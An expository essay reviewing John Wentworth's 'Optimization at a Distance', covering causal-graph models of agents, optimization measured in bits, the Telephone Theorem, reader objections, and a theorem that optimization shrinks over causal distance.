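# John Wentworth's "Optimization at a Distance" as an Account of Agency

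## The ideas the post was built from, up to 2021

In *Optimization at a Distance*, John Wentworth (2022) proposed that what we call agents are systems that optimize things far away from themselves. "Far away" means that many layers of cause and effect lie between the agent and whatever it steers. Little information gets through those layers, so he redefined an agent's actions and observations as the small summary that does. The post, on the forum LessWrong, is short and builds on earlier work: a way of drawing agents inside a diagram of causes, a notion of optimization from 2008, and two results Wentworth published in 2021.

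### Agents inside a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by one-way arrows of influence, with no loops. For example, the temperature of a room at noon influences a thermostat's sensor reading, which influences the heater's switch, which influences the temperature at one o'clock. The arrows don't form a loop, even though the room and the thermostat affect each other, because the noon and one o'clock temperatures are separate variables. Wentworth treats the physical world as one enormous causal graph.

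To find an agent in the graph, a modeller draws a line around some of the variables and calls the inside "agent" and the outside "environment". This line is called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Arrows into the agent are observations, and arrows out of it are actions. A boundary around the thermostat's sensor and switch has one arrow in, from the noon temperature, and one out, to the temperature an hour later.

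Real agents rarely have such a clear boundary. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the problems with applying theories of rational action to agents that are part of the world they act on. Their character Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures. Emmy plays "real life". She is smaller than her environment, is made of the same stuff, and has no controller. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the standard mathematical model of an ideal learner, describes an agent like Alexei, which exchanges actions, observations and rewards with an environment that does not contain it. For Emmy, it is unclear what the channels are. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, whether one robot's decision controls one body or two depends on where the modeller draws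 the boundary around "yourself".

Wentworth's 2022 post starts from this worry, which he broke into three problems with the Cartesian boundary. His answer depends on an account of what optimization is.

### Optimization as reaching a small target

The account he used goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky measured optimization by how small a target a process has hit. His method needs a preference ordering over outcomes and a measure of the space of possible outcomes, which can be a simple count if the space is finite. The amount of optimization, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of one over the share of the space that ranks at least as high as the actual outcome. An outcome in the top 1/1,024 of the possibilities represents 10 bits of optimization, and one in the top millionth represents about 20.

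Yudkowsky himself raised a weakness of this measure. If a coin is flipped thirty times, whatever string comes up is a one-in-a-billion hit for a hypothetical mind that wanted exactly that string. He replied that positing an optimizer must help with prediction. An observer uses some of the evidence to infer what the mind wants and how powerful it is, and the rest of the evidence must then be easier to describe than it would be without the mind. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" is already the shortest description.

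Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, made a different complaint in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008), an essay from a few weeks earlier. He pointed out that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically out of reach if the space has no helpful structure. The size of the target therefore cannot measure how good the searcher is. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky distinguished optimization power, the ability to shape the world, from intelligence, which is doing so with little time, computation and equipment. Counting bits measures only optimization power. That is enough for Wentworth's purposes, since he wanted to know whether a system steers something at all.

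In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from any of a broad set of starting configurations (the basin of attraction) into a much smaller target set, and that keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. One example is a sealed chamber containing builders, lumber, food and blueprints. The builders will produce a house, and if someone knocks out a wall at night, they will replace it in the morning. Another is a short program that computes the square root of two, which will still converge on the same answer if someone overwrites its current estimate while it runs. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, and neither is a satellite, because it does not return to its old orbit after a nudge.

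Flint's account differs from Yudkowsky's in two ways that matter here. First, Yudkowsky looks at a piece of the world that some mind has already worked on and asks how improbable the result is. Flint looks at the whole system, builders and house together, and does not assume that it splits into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A tree, for example, grows towards a fairly definite form, but it makes no sense to ask which part of it is doing the optimizing. Second, Yudkowsky identifies optimization by improbability, while Flint identifies it by robustness to disturbance. Flint counts even a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as a weak case. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over obstacles makes the system a stronger case because it can then cope with more kinds of interference.

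### Utility as description length

Wentworth's first contribution was to express "pushing the world into a small set of states" in terms of information theory, in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (February 2021). If a model assigns a state probability *p*, the best code for that model uses log₂(1/*p*) bits to describe the state, so likelier states have shorter descriptions. Wentworth defines optimizing the world as bringing it into states with short descriptions, under a model in which the desired states are the likely ones.

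Any utility function *u* over finitely many states supplies such a model. Give each state a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility, then divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. With three states of utility 2, 1 and 0, the raw weights are 4, 2 and 1, and their total is 7:

| Utility | Probability in the model | Code length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4/7 | 0.81 |
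| 1 | 2/7 | 1.81 |
| 0 | 1/7 | 2.81 |

The code length of each state is log₂7 minus its utility, so raising expected utility by one unit shortens the expected description by one bit. If all three states are equally likely, expected utility is 1 and the expected length is 1.81 bits. An agent that makes the best state certain raises expected utility to 2 and reduces the expected length to 0.81 bits. Utilities have no natural scale, though. Doubling all three preserves every preference but changes the weights to 16, 4 and 1, so each step down the ranking adds two bits to the code length instead of one. A utility function therefore corresponds to a family of models, one for each choice of scale.

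Wentworth's formal definition allows for Flint's concerns. An optimizer takes a setting of the world's adjustable parameters and returns one with a shorter expected description, and it should do this from many different starting settings. The optimizer need not be a separate part of the world. A physical system qualifies if its parameters move over time toward settings with shorter expected descriptions.

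With this translation, the expected code length splits into two terms that are never negative. One is the entropy of the world's actual distribution, which measures how unpredictable the world is. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in bits how far the actual distribution departs from the model. If the entropy cannot change, maximizing utility means minimizing the divergence, which makes the world as similar to the model as possible.

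The three states show why that condition matters. When all of them are equally likely, the 1.81 bits consist of 1.58 bits of entropy and 0.22 of divergence. When the best state is certain, the entropy is zero and the divergence is 0.81. So an agent that can bring about any state ends up *further* from the model than it began, and a world that matched the model perfectly would take 1.38 bits, more than the 0.81 the agent can achieve. Wentworth's remedy was to enlarge the description of the world until the entropy is constant. Suppose an agent can set some variable either by flipping a coin or by rolling a die. In the enlarged description, the flip and the roll both always happen, both results are included, and the agent chooses only which of them the variable copies. The total entropy is then the same whichever it picks, and the added variables can be treated as irrelevant in the model. The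 slogan about making the world look like a model holds for this enlarged world.

Readers found a harder case in utilities without an upper limit. A code length cannot fall below zero, so every model has a best possible state, whereas an agent that values each additional paperclip equally has none. Utilities without a lower limit cause no trouble, since they just give probabilities ever closer to zero. Utilities without an upper limit make the weights sum to infinity, so they cannot be scaled into probabilities. Wentworth replied that one should build the infinite case as a limit of finite ones. If the number of paperclips is capped below some number *n*, the weights add up to 2ⁿ − 1, and a world with *x* paperclips has a code length of almost exactly *n* − *x* bits. As the cap rises, *n* goes to infinity, but it is the same for every world, so it cancels when two worlds are compared, and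 a world with three more paperclips still needs three fewer bits. This preserves every comparison between states, but the agent can no longer be described literally as shortening a finite description. That loss is small, because choices depend only on comparisons.

Another reader doubted that the number of bits tracks anything we care about. Given a wall with a hundred cubbyholes in ten rows, one person might want ten heavy rocks in the bottom row and another might want them in the top row. Each goal picks out one arrangement from the same number of possibilities, about 44 bits if the rocks are interchangeable, but the second takes far more lifting. Wentworth answered that lifting uses energy, which is scarce and could have been used to shorten the description of some other part of the world. The bit count is right only if it includes that other part too. This is a fair answer, but it means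 that a bit count for one part of the world does not measure the effort of the agent acting there, much as Legg had said of Yudkowsky's version.

### The Telephone Theorem

Distance first came in with *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), which Wentworth named after the children's game in which a whispered message passes down a line of people and comes out garbled. In the theorem, layers of a causal graph take the place of the people. A layer, usually called a Markov blanket, is a set of variables through which all influence between two parts of the graph must pass. For example, successive shells of air surround a hot toaster, and the toaster can affect a thermometer across the kitchen only through each shell in turn. Layers can also be complete snapshots of a system at successive moments.

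*All* influence must pass through the layer. One reader objected that people often lose information and recover it later, for instance by asking the speaker to repeat it. But the speaker's memory held the information all along, so a proper layer has to include that memory.

Call the original message M₀ and the later layers M₁, M₂ and so on. The mutual information between M₀ and a later layer is how much knowing that layer reduces one's uncertainty about M₀, measured in bits. This number never rises along the chain, because each layer receives information about M₀ only through the layer before it. This is a standard result called the data processing inequality. The number also cannot fall below zero, so it must level off if it starts out finite. Once it is close to its final level, each further layer can lose only a little more information about M₀.

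Suppose the message is a single yes or no, and each person passes on the wrong answer one time in ten. The first listener has 0.53 bits of information about the original and the tenth has 0.008, and the amount approaches zero as the line gets longer. But if every player reliably repeats the right number of words in a message, even while garbling the words themselves, information about its length reaches the end of the line intact.

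The second half of the theorem states what must hold for information to survive from one layer to the next. If Mₙ₊₁ carries exactly as much information about M₀ as Mₙ did, then the two values in any pair that the layers can take together must give the same probabilities for M₀. If fₙ(Mₙ) stands for the probabilities computed from layer *n*, then fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with certainty. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. Some feature of one layer always equals a corresponding feature of the next, and that feature carries all the information the layers contain about the source. The two functions may differ. For example, air some way from the toaster is predictably cooler than the toaster, but correcting for the difference recovers the original temperature, so cooling alone loses no information, though random air currents do.

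Wentworth's main physical example is a sealed box of gas, with snapshots of all its molecules as the layers. Collisions amplify tiny uncertainties until almost every detail of the starting arrangement is lost. The energy, number of molecules and volume stay constant, so they carry whatever information about the distant past remains. Physicists describe a gas by these same quantities or equivalent ones. Wentworth took this as a sign that the concepts people use are mostly summaries of the information that remains relevant at a distance.

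His other example shows that the constraint need not hold exactly at any layer. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece, each with an independent random error of typical size σ, and throws the first away. They then cut two more to match each of those, and so on. Any single string becomes a worse record of the original with each round, and after a hundred rounds its typical error is 10σ. The average length of all the strings in a round has a typical error of σ√((2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ) after *n* rounds, which is 0.71σ after one round, 0.94σ after three, and never more than σ. The errors in a round are independent, so they largely cancel, and the averages of successive rounds get closer together without ever quite coinciding. The average therefore preserves information about the first string forever, although no single string holds that average and it carries over only approximately from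 each round to the next.

Leon Lang, a mathematician who commented at length under the post, gave what he called an uncharitable summary of the theorem. To guess M₀ from a distant layer, it is enough to keep the probabilities for M₀ that the layer implies, which is true by definition, and those probabilities eventually settle down because the layers cannot keep losing information forever. He found the mathematics close to tautological, but the proof non-trivial and the result interesting. His criticism seems right about the proof but somewhat harsh about the theorem's use, since the gas example turns a general truth into a procedure, which is to look for what stays constant from layer to layer. However, the theorem gives no method for finding such quantities in an unfamiliar system. Lang also noticed that the theorem fixes one source and describes what can be learned about it from distant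 layers, while Wentworth's claim about human concepts requires something like the reverse, a summary of a nearby thing that is enough to predict all sorts of distant ones.

Lang later reexamined the theorem with Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner, and in a separate technical document they gave a full proof, including the limiting case that the 2021 argument had only sketched. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* (2023), an appendix to their review of Wentworth's research, warns that in cases like the strings the constraint fails at every layer with probability one. Only the size of the mismatch shrinks as the layers go by, though a common misreading is that the failures become rarer. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in *A rough and incomplete review* (2023) that the theorem applies only to infinitely many layers, and that its conclusion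 is not the limit of any sensible statement about finitely many. This objection matters for an account of agency because every real agent is a finite number of layers away from what it steers.

The most serious gap for the 2022 post is that the theorem puts no limit on how much information survives. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed this out, and noted that the theorem holds just as well for a chain in which every layer copies the last one perfectly. Some natural systems come close to this. When a reader mentioned starlight, which seems to cross light-years in a single hop, Wentworth replied that the light passes through many layers, each of which conserves the information almost perfectly. The information that gets through is then as rich as the image the light carries. In the discussion under the theorem, Wentworth treated a low-dimensional summary, one that a few numbers can express, as something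 still to be shown, and hoped for simple conditions that would guarantee it. Elsewhere he cited the theorem as if it already provided one. In 2023 he conceded that intuitions from physics had led him to read "deterministic constraint" as more or less implying "low-dimensional", and that in general the implication is arguably false. The 2022 post therefore adds to the theorem an assumption about the world, that an agent and its distant target interact through a *small* summary, which is plausible for gases and doubtful for starlight.

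## The argument of May 2022 and the first objections

Wentworth began the post with the usual picture, in which an agent sits behind a Cartesian boundary and its actions steer some variables towards particular values. He then listed three problems with this picture.

### Three problems with the boundary

Far too much crosses the boundary. A person's whole skin is in contact with the world, and molecules in the hair bump at random into molecules of air. Each bump is an arrow across the boundary, so it should count as an action or an observation, but intuitively it is neither. At most, the person observes a temperature and a pressure, each of which summarizes a vast number of bumps.

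The boundary also moves, so no single physical surface always matches what we mean by "the agent". When Wentworth drives, he often identifies with the car rather than with his body, and he notes that people who lose a limb stop identifying with it. He had also heard that potty training upsets children because they still identify with what they are throwing away.

Finally, the picture lets anything count as an agent. If we draw a boundary around a rock and call its effects on its surroundings "actions", we can say that the rock is optimizing those actions, since it "wants" to do whatever it does and succeeds perfectly. Wentworth concluded that an agent in any interesting sense must optimize something in the environment, away from itself.

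### Distance in layers

Wentworth proposed considering only agents that optimize things far away from themselves, across many layers of the graph. For example, someone planning a party acts now to affect what happens on Saturday. The layers in between might be snapshots of the whole universe at successive moments, though there are usually many other ways to draw them. The proposal also covers a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. This seems a harder case because the program's objective seems close to it, but the reward comes later, and the program's actions affect it only by a complicated path through the environment.

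Wentworth credited Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, with the idea that "optimization far away" might matter. Shimi's *Locality of goals* (2020) measures a goal's locality by how far from the system one must look to check whether the system has achieved it. "My sensor reads 23" is a very local goal, keeping a room at 23 °C is less local, and preventing every death from cancer is less local still. A comment under that essay, apparently by Wentworth, already made the point that if a goal concerns only things outside some layer around a variable X, it depends only on the summary of X that gets through the layer. In 2022 Wentworth made distance a requirement for being an interesting agent, rather than a property that goals have to varying degrees, and he measured it in layers instead of by radius.

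David Johnston, a reader of the post, suggested instead that the interesting optimizers are those that affect parts of the environment that are large relative to their own size. He noted that an agent's size makes no difference in Wentworth's scheme, because the information lost over a given distance is the same for a large agent as for a small one.

Another difficulty is that "many layers" means little until someone specifies how finely to divide the path. Snapshots every second give sixty times as many layers as snapshots every minute, even though the party is no further away. In the comments on a follow-up post, *Distributed Decisions* (2022), Wentworth admitted that he did not yet have a precise idea of what a summary has to be conserved *over*, which might be several scales of length or time or some more abstract kind of distance.

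### Actions and observations as summaries

Wentworth meant distance to deal with the problem of the rock. For the other two, he used the Telephone Theorem and assumed that the summary that survives many layers is typically small. An agent's actions are then the contents of the summary that travels out towards the target, and its observations are the contents of the summary that travels in.

The bumping air molecules can then be ignored, because almost nothing about them survives except through a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth wrote that the bumps mostly have no impact on things far away. This is slightly imprecise, because their influence persists and even grows, as in the sealed box of gas, but the information needed to steer with it is lost.

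A reader called Pattern objected that small things, such as viruses, sometimes have large consequences. Wentworth agreed, and said that the physical size of an interaction is therefore an imperfect guide to whether it is small in the sense that matters. This is not a problem for the definition, which depends on what survives the layers and not on size. Neither of them mentioned that the definition also doesn't require an agent to choose its actions or know about them. If a traveller unknowingly brings an infection to a city, the infection is part of what gets through, so it is one of the traveller's "actions" in the new sense.

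The redefinition also lets the boundary move. For a driver on the way to an airport, a boundary at the driver's skin takes in the grip of the hands and the pressure of a foot, while a boundary at the body of the car takes in the angle of the wheels and the vibration of the engine. The information that lasts, such as where the car is going and when it will get there, passes through both. Since the summary consists of what survives *all* the layers, it makes little difference which of the early ones we call the boundary. Wentworth suggested that we could stop tying the boundary to any particular cut through the graph. He added that moving it to a totally different part of the world may change which agent we are talking about, but he gave no rule for how far it can move before that happens.

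Shimi worried that this definition of observations assumes the agent already has the right ontology, or set of concepts for describing the world. A summary might contain the temperature of a room, for example, even if the agent has no concept of temperature. He suggested fixing this by letting an agent's observations be about the contents of the summary without covering all of them. Wentworth did not respond. Shimi's fix seems sensible, but it means the summary only limits what an agent can observe, and we would have to look inside the agent to find out what it does observe.

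Leon Lang, the mathematician who had commented on the Telephone Theorem, took the post to imply that a variable is more action-like the more information about it survives far away. He then asked whether a laser that sends the text of the Bible into empty space is optimizing, since the beam carries a rich summary but may never hit anything. Lang thought it was, because the beam carries its own content into its future state, and he summed up the post's view as "large information at a distance equals optimization". Nobody answered him. His equation seems wrong, because a laser that flashes random letters transmits at least as much information but doesn't steer the beam towards any particular text. Optimization at a distance needs both a channel along which information survives and something that uses the channel to make a few outcomes much more likely than the rest.

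Wentworth pictured this as a phased array, many small antennas controlled together so that their waves add up to a strong wave that travels far. If a hundred antennas each send a wave of height 1 and the waves arrive in step, the combined wave has a height of 100. If their timing is random, the typical height is only about 10. He imagined an agent's many small actions, spread over space and time, similarly adding up to a coherent influence on a distant target. This analogy adds coordination, which is not part of the Telephone Theorem, and suggests why the effects of random bumps fade while those of planned actions can reach far away. Wentworth did not derive from the theorem that small actions add up in this way.

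The array in his drawing only transmits. A reader called tailcalled objected that it leaves out long chains in which the agent and the environment affect each other in turn many times over, and that handling such chains well is one of the harder parts of agency. Wentworth replied that the picture generalizes easily to a combined transmitter and receiver, which was "obviously the right way" to model agents. In *Distributed Decisions* he explained that he had left inputs out of the drawing for simplicity, and that an optimizer may interact back and forth with its target.

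The return path is easy to draw but harder to define. Suppose that two people haggle over a used car and settle on a price. The price persists into the distant future, and they determined it jointly, so it is unclear whether it counts as the buyer's action or the buyer's observation. In the comments on *Distributed Decisions*, Wentworth conceded that his posts had not established a causal direction that distinguishes actions from observations, and that this could be a "hairy issue" where both sides jointly determine part of the summary.

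### Near goals that mimic far ones

When Shimi first suggested that far-away optimization might matter, Wentworth had an objection based on dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from a final goal and gives each earlier state a value according to what it leads to. If an agent cares about a distant variable X, with utility function *u*, we can define a new utility function over the agent's own actions A:

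u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)]

The right-hand side is the expected utility of X if A is set from outside, which is what "do" indicates.

Suppose a host values a good party at 1 and a bad party at 0. The party will be good with probability 0.9 if the guests are free that evening, and with probability 0.1 if they aren't. Those two probabilities are therefore the values of the two states one layer back from the party. Inviting the guests today gives an 80% chance that they are free, so its value is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Inviting them next week gives a 30% chance, so its value is 0.34. A host who didn't care about parties, but valued sending invitations today at 0.74 and sending them next week at 0.34, would make the same choice. Every distant goal can be replaced with a nearby one in this way, so the requirement of distance may seem to have no content.

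Wentworth replied that optimization far away is always equivalent to some optimization nearby, but optimization nearby need not be equivalent to any optimization far away. Nearly every system optimizes its own actions in the trivial sense, he argued, so it is no surprise that the interesting ones do too. Shimi recalled their old discussion as being about counting, because there seem to be more ways to optimize things nearby than to optimize one specific part of what is far away.

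The post has no worked example of this asymmetry, but a small one is easy to construct. Suppose a system outputs three bits and its target receives only their parity, which is whether the number of ones is even or odd. Of the eight possible outputs, four (000, 011, 101 and 110) are even and four are odd. Whatever the system's utility function over the target, u′ must give all the even outputs the same value, and likewise all the odd ones. No goal about the target can therefore produce a preference for 000 over each of the other seven outputs. If utilities can only be 0 or 1, there are 256 utility functions over the outputs, and only 4 correspond to a goal about parity. Wentworth's reply and Shimi's intuition about counting are both correct.

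But this does not exclude the rock. A system that always emits 000, whatever happens, maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to even parity and 0 to odd. Emitting 011 would have scored just as well, but 000 still achieves the maximum. A system stuck on any other output likewise maximizes a suitable function of parity. Although distance rules out most utility functions over the outputs, it doesn't rule out any fixed behaviour, so the account needs a further condition to exclude the rock.

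Abram Demski's *Meaning and Agency* (2023) gives its own account of when one agent should regard something else as an agent, and notes that it resembles Wentworth's. It also offers another reason to prefer the distant description. Demski considers a smart thermostat, which can be described as controlling the temperature of the whole house, which it has to estimate, or as selecting whichever switch setting has the highest expected value. The second description works only if the utility function includes the thermostat's beliefs about the house. The host's 0.74 likewise depends on a belief about when guests are free. If the host hears that a rival party is planned for the same evening, the values of the invitations change, but the value of a good party does not. A near utility function could account for this only by giving a value to every action under every possible piece of news. Demski expects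 the distant description to be simpler for things that are good at controlling. This is an argument from simplicity, so it favours one of two equivalent descriptions without showing that the near one is false.

Wentworth acknowledged that he had only dismissed one counterargument. He had not shown that distance is a non-trivial condition, meaning that some systems optimize at a distance and others don't, and he promised a post on this within the next few weeks. His sequence *Basic Foundations for Agent Models* has four posts after this one. They concern the loss of optimization over distance, the problem of measuring utility, distributed decisions and general-purpose search, and none of their titles suggests a proof of non-triviality. The closest thing seems to be an aside in *Distributed Decisions*. Wentworth describes arranging to watch a favourite film in the evening, which means steering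 his future self and surroundings into the few states in which the film is playing. He adds that a rock would not be well described by a utility function over such things. He gives no proof, and the parity example shows why one is needed. A utility function that is highest when the rock is still where it was this morning describes the rock very well.

### Rocks, bacteria and missing conditions

Comments on the original post had already raised this difficulty in other ways. Bird Concept thought that Wentworth had missed the real reason a rock is not an optimizer. A messy room is sometimes cleaner after a human has been in it, and a bowl of sweets soon empties when a child is put in front of it. These changes would be very unlikely without the human or the child, whereas a room with a rock in the corner develops much as it would without the rock. Wentworth answered "Exactly!" and said that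 this was the intuition behind optimization at a distance.

Bird Concept's idea differs slightly from distance, because it compares the world with the object to the world without it, while distance concerns where the effects appear. The comparison does better with a rock in a corner, but it has trouble with a rock that props open a door, since the rock makes the door far more likely to be open.

A reader called aysja raised a similar case, in which someone presses buttons according to the internal state of a rock, so that the rock affects distant things through the person. Drawing the boundary around both seemed odd to aysja, because the human is clearly the optimizer, but drawing it around either one alone also seemed wrong, since each depends on the other. Wentworth replied that the post was not meant to settle such questions. He said that some boundaries are more natural than others, and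 that he was "just laying some groundwork/necessary conditions". He added that he had left out one necessary condition, robustness, which means that the optimization should still work when the environment changes. He said that a rock doesn't look like an optimizer because it lacks robustness.

The post uses distance to answer the rock problem, but this reply treats distance as one necessary condition among several and rules out the rock with a different one. The reply's version is more defensible, as a small change to the parity example shows. Suppose a coin flip in the environment supplies a fourth bit, and the target receives the parity of all four. A system that always emits 000 now produces even parity only half the time, while a system that detects the coin's value and adds a one to its output whenever the coin shows one produces it every time. Compared with the second system, the first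 no longer looks like a maximizer, unless its goal is indifferent between even and odd. However, robustness does not single out what most people would call agents, because a wire that copies the coin's value into one of the outputs passes the same test.

The other example aysja gave was bacteria. A bacterium following a chemical gradient towards food looks like an agent, but the chemicals are right next to it and it eats them more or less where it is. Wentworth answered that most agent-like things that last, including humans and bacteria, are optimizing their own *future* state, which is far from their present decisions.

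The biology supports him. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he described how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. A molecule on the cell's surface gains phosphate groups when it senses sugar and loses them at a regular rate. If the concentration stays high, the number of phosphates drifts back to its baseline, so a high number means the sugar is increasing and a low number means it is decreasing. The bacterium keeps swimming when the trend is upwards, but stops, tumbles, and sets off in a random direction when the trend is downwards. Each measurement is very noisy at that scale, and each swim is a small step, so many layers separate any one decision from arrival at the sugar.

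But if a bacterium's future state counts as far away, a rock's does too, which strengthens the case for calling the rock an optimizer. Another reader, ryan_b, recalled a story about a lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann, though he could not find its source. If evolutionary success means sending one's information into the future, then atoms do it very well, because most of them are so stable. By that standard, ryan_b suggested, a rock is optimizing for being a rock in the future. The rock's shape tomorrow is many layers away from its shape today, and nearly all the information about today's shape gets through.

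Robustness again distinguishes the bacterium from the rock, because the bacterium returns to the sugar if someone moves it away, while a chipped rock stays chipped. Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* already required this robustness. Wentworth's proposal needs a similar requirement, but his post doesn't include one.

Shimi argued that the real difficulty is telling a creature like a chimpanzee, about which we have very little data, from an agent that is working against us, not telling a rock from a human. An incompetent agent, he said, can fail so often that its behaviour doesn't look like an agent's unless one already understands how it works inside. He thought the post assumed this problem away, and Wentworth did not reply. The objection is fair if the post is read as a method for detecting agents. It is weaker against a claim about necessary conditions, since a clumsy agent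 may still be aiming at something far away. But a test that counts only reliable success will miss clumsy agents, so requiring robustness as well as distance makes the test stricter and the problem worse.

Martín Soto asked about an agent that cares only about variables very close to itself, and suggested in Wentworth's defence that almost any such agent would have to control distant things to protect the near ones. Wentworth rejected this defence. He said that if an agent doesn't care about anything far away, even as a means, then "I probably just don't care about that agent", because it will stay in its tiny corner of the universe and mostly be irrelevant to him. He was therefore leaving out agents with purely local goals because they would hardly affect anyone else, not claiming that they are impossible.

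## The results that followed and the criticism of their basis

Wentworth's May 2022 proposal needed a way to measure how much an agent steers something many layers away. That same month, he chose a measure and proved that the amount of steering, measured this way, can only shrink on the way to the target.

### Bits lost over a distance

Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. Someone tips the box on its side and shakes it, and the marble settles in one of the four lowest slots, each equally likely. This halves the number of possibilities twice, which counts as two bits of optimization. In general, Wentworth counts bits as the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes with the optimizer and a reference distribution of what would happen without it. Unlike Yudkowsky's measure, this one doesn't require ranking outcomes, so it counts any departure from the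 reference, wanted or not.

Let M₀ be the optimizer's direct output, and M₁, M₂ and so on the layers between it and the target. The theorem assumes that only the optimizer differs between the two cases, so each layer responds to the previous one in the same way in both. Writing D for the divergence, we can expand the divergence of two adjacent layers taken together in two ways:

D(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁) = D(Mᵢ) + D(Mᵢ₊₁ | Mᵢ)

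D(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁) = D(Mᵢ₊₁) + D(Mᵢ | Mᵢ₊₁)

The last term in each line is the average divergence that remains in one layer when we know the other. In the first line it is zero, because Mᵢ₊₁ responds to Mᵢ identically in both cases. In the second line it is at least zero, because a KL divergence is never negative. So D(Mᵢ) is at least as large as D(Mᵢ₊₁), and the difference between them is D(Mᵢ | Mᵢ₊₁).

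For example, an agent presses one of four buttons, and the reference is a random press. The agent's choice diverges from the reference by 2 bits. Each layer passes the value on correctly with probability 0.7, and otherwise gives one of the other three with equal probability. At the first layer the right value has probability 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, compared with 0.25 each in the reference, so the divergence is 0.64 bits. At the second layer the right value has probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52, and the divergence falls to 0.24 bits. After ten layers it is less than 0.0001 bits.

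The theorem holds for any finite number of layers, which is an advantage over the Telephone Theorem. But it gives only an upper limit. If each layer copies the last one perfectly, both bits arrive.

Leon Lang pointed out that the result is already in a standard textbook, Cover and Thomas's *Elements of Information Theory*, as a version of the second law of thermodynamics. If the reference distribution is uniform at every layer, entropy rises as the divergence falls, so the order that an optimizer creates fades with distance, which Lang illustrated by saying that rooms don't stay tidy. Wentworth had assumed that someone had already proved the result, but he hadn't expected to find it in a book he owned.

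Lang also doubted that the proof fits Wentworth's drawing, in which some arrows point back from later layers to earlier ones. In his example, M₀ influences M₂, which influences M₁. The probability of M₂ given M₁ then depends on how common each value of M₂ was to begin with, and the optimizer changes that. Wentworth replied that the direction of the arrows shouldn't matter, because each layer mediates between everything before it and everything after it. He seems to be right, because M₀ reaches M₂ without passing through M₁ in Lang's example, so M₁ isn't a layer between them. If M₂ is a dial that the agent sets and M₁ is a blurry photograph of the dial, the photograph carries fewer bits than the dial, as the theorem predicts when M₂ is placed before M₁.

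Another reader argued that an early step can make a later one more effective, so that optimization grows along the way. This can happen if optimization is measured by entropy removed. Suppose a number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 8, and an agent restricts it to 1 through 4. A machine then turns every number from 1 to 4 into a 1 and leaves the rest alone. Without the agent, the machine's output would have two bits of entropy, but with the agent it is always 1. The agent has therefore removed one bit of entropy from its own output and two bits from the machine's. The divergence is one bit in both places, because the machine would have produced a 1 half the time without the agent. The theorem therefore holds for divergence from the reference but not for entropy removed, although the two measures agree in the marble example.

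One consequence of Wentworth's measure surprised readers. If someone sends a server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, and it goes on to optimize the whole world, the sender has done little optimization by this measure, because the chance of typing those lines at random isn't that small. Wentworth accepted this, but added that the sender has not chosen what the superintelligence will aim for, and that choosing it would take more bits. This is a reasonable answer if we want to measure control, but it means that the number of bits doesn't measure how large or how harmful the consequences are.

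### The reference distribution

Random typing is a convenient reference, but it is not obviously the right one. A reader applied the theorem to an online game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second. A player makes 36 million choices in an hour, so even perfect play cannot bring about an outcome whose probability under random inputs was below 1 in 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Others objected that a game without a player receives no inputs. Under that reference any key press has probability zero, so the divergence is infinite and the bound rules nothing out.

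Wentworth had suggested several reference distributions without choosing among them. One could, for instance, compare a trained neural network with a randomly initialized one, or the result of a search with the first candidates it tried. Wentworth agreed with a reader who said that the origin of the reference distribution was outside the scope of Wentworth's work, much like the origin of the probabilities in statistical mechanics.

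The objection is weaker further from the agent. Suppose that without the agent, button 1 always goes down, and that the agent presses button 2. The divergence at the output is infinite. After one noisy layer, though, button 1 has a probability of 0.7 under the reference and 0.1 with the agent, with the reverse for button 2. The divergence is then 1.68 bits, which is a meaningful limit on the divergence anywhere further out. Still, the same press gave 0.64 bits at the same layer when the reference was random, so the number of bits depends heavily on the choice of reference, which the theory doesn't specify.

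In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) hoped to find a standard measure of optimization comparable to Claude Shannon's measure of information. They too took a default distribution as given. They did not discuss the loss theorem, but they examined Wentworth's earlier translation of utility into description length and doubted that it gives a useful measure, because the number of bits changes with the scale of the utility function. In the comments, a reader called the default distribution "the entire problem, basically". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and if we know how likely a taco is by default in each place, we already know most of what we wanted to measure.

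A sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), sets out six formal requirements for a measure of optimization. For example, the measure should not depend on the scale or zero point of the utility function, it should be positive exactly when expected utility rises, and the optimization in a gamble should be the average of the optimization in its outcomes. The paper proves that any measure meeting all six is expected utility on some chosen scale. Scott Garrabrant's proposal does not meet the averaging requirement. It measures the optimization in an action as the smallest divergence from the default that would have achieved at least as much expected utility.

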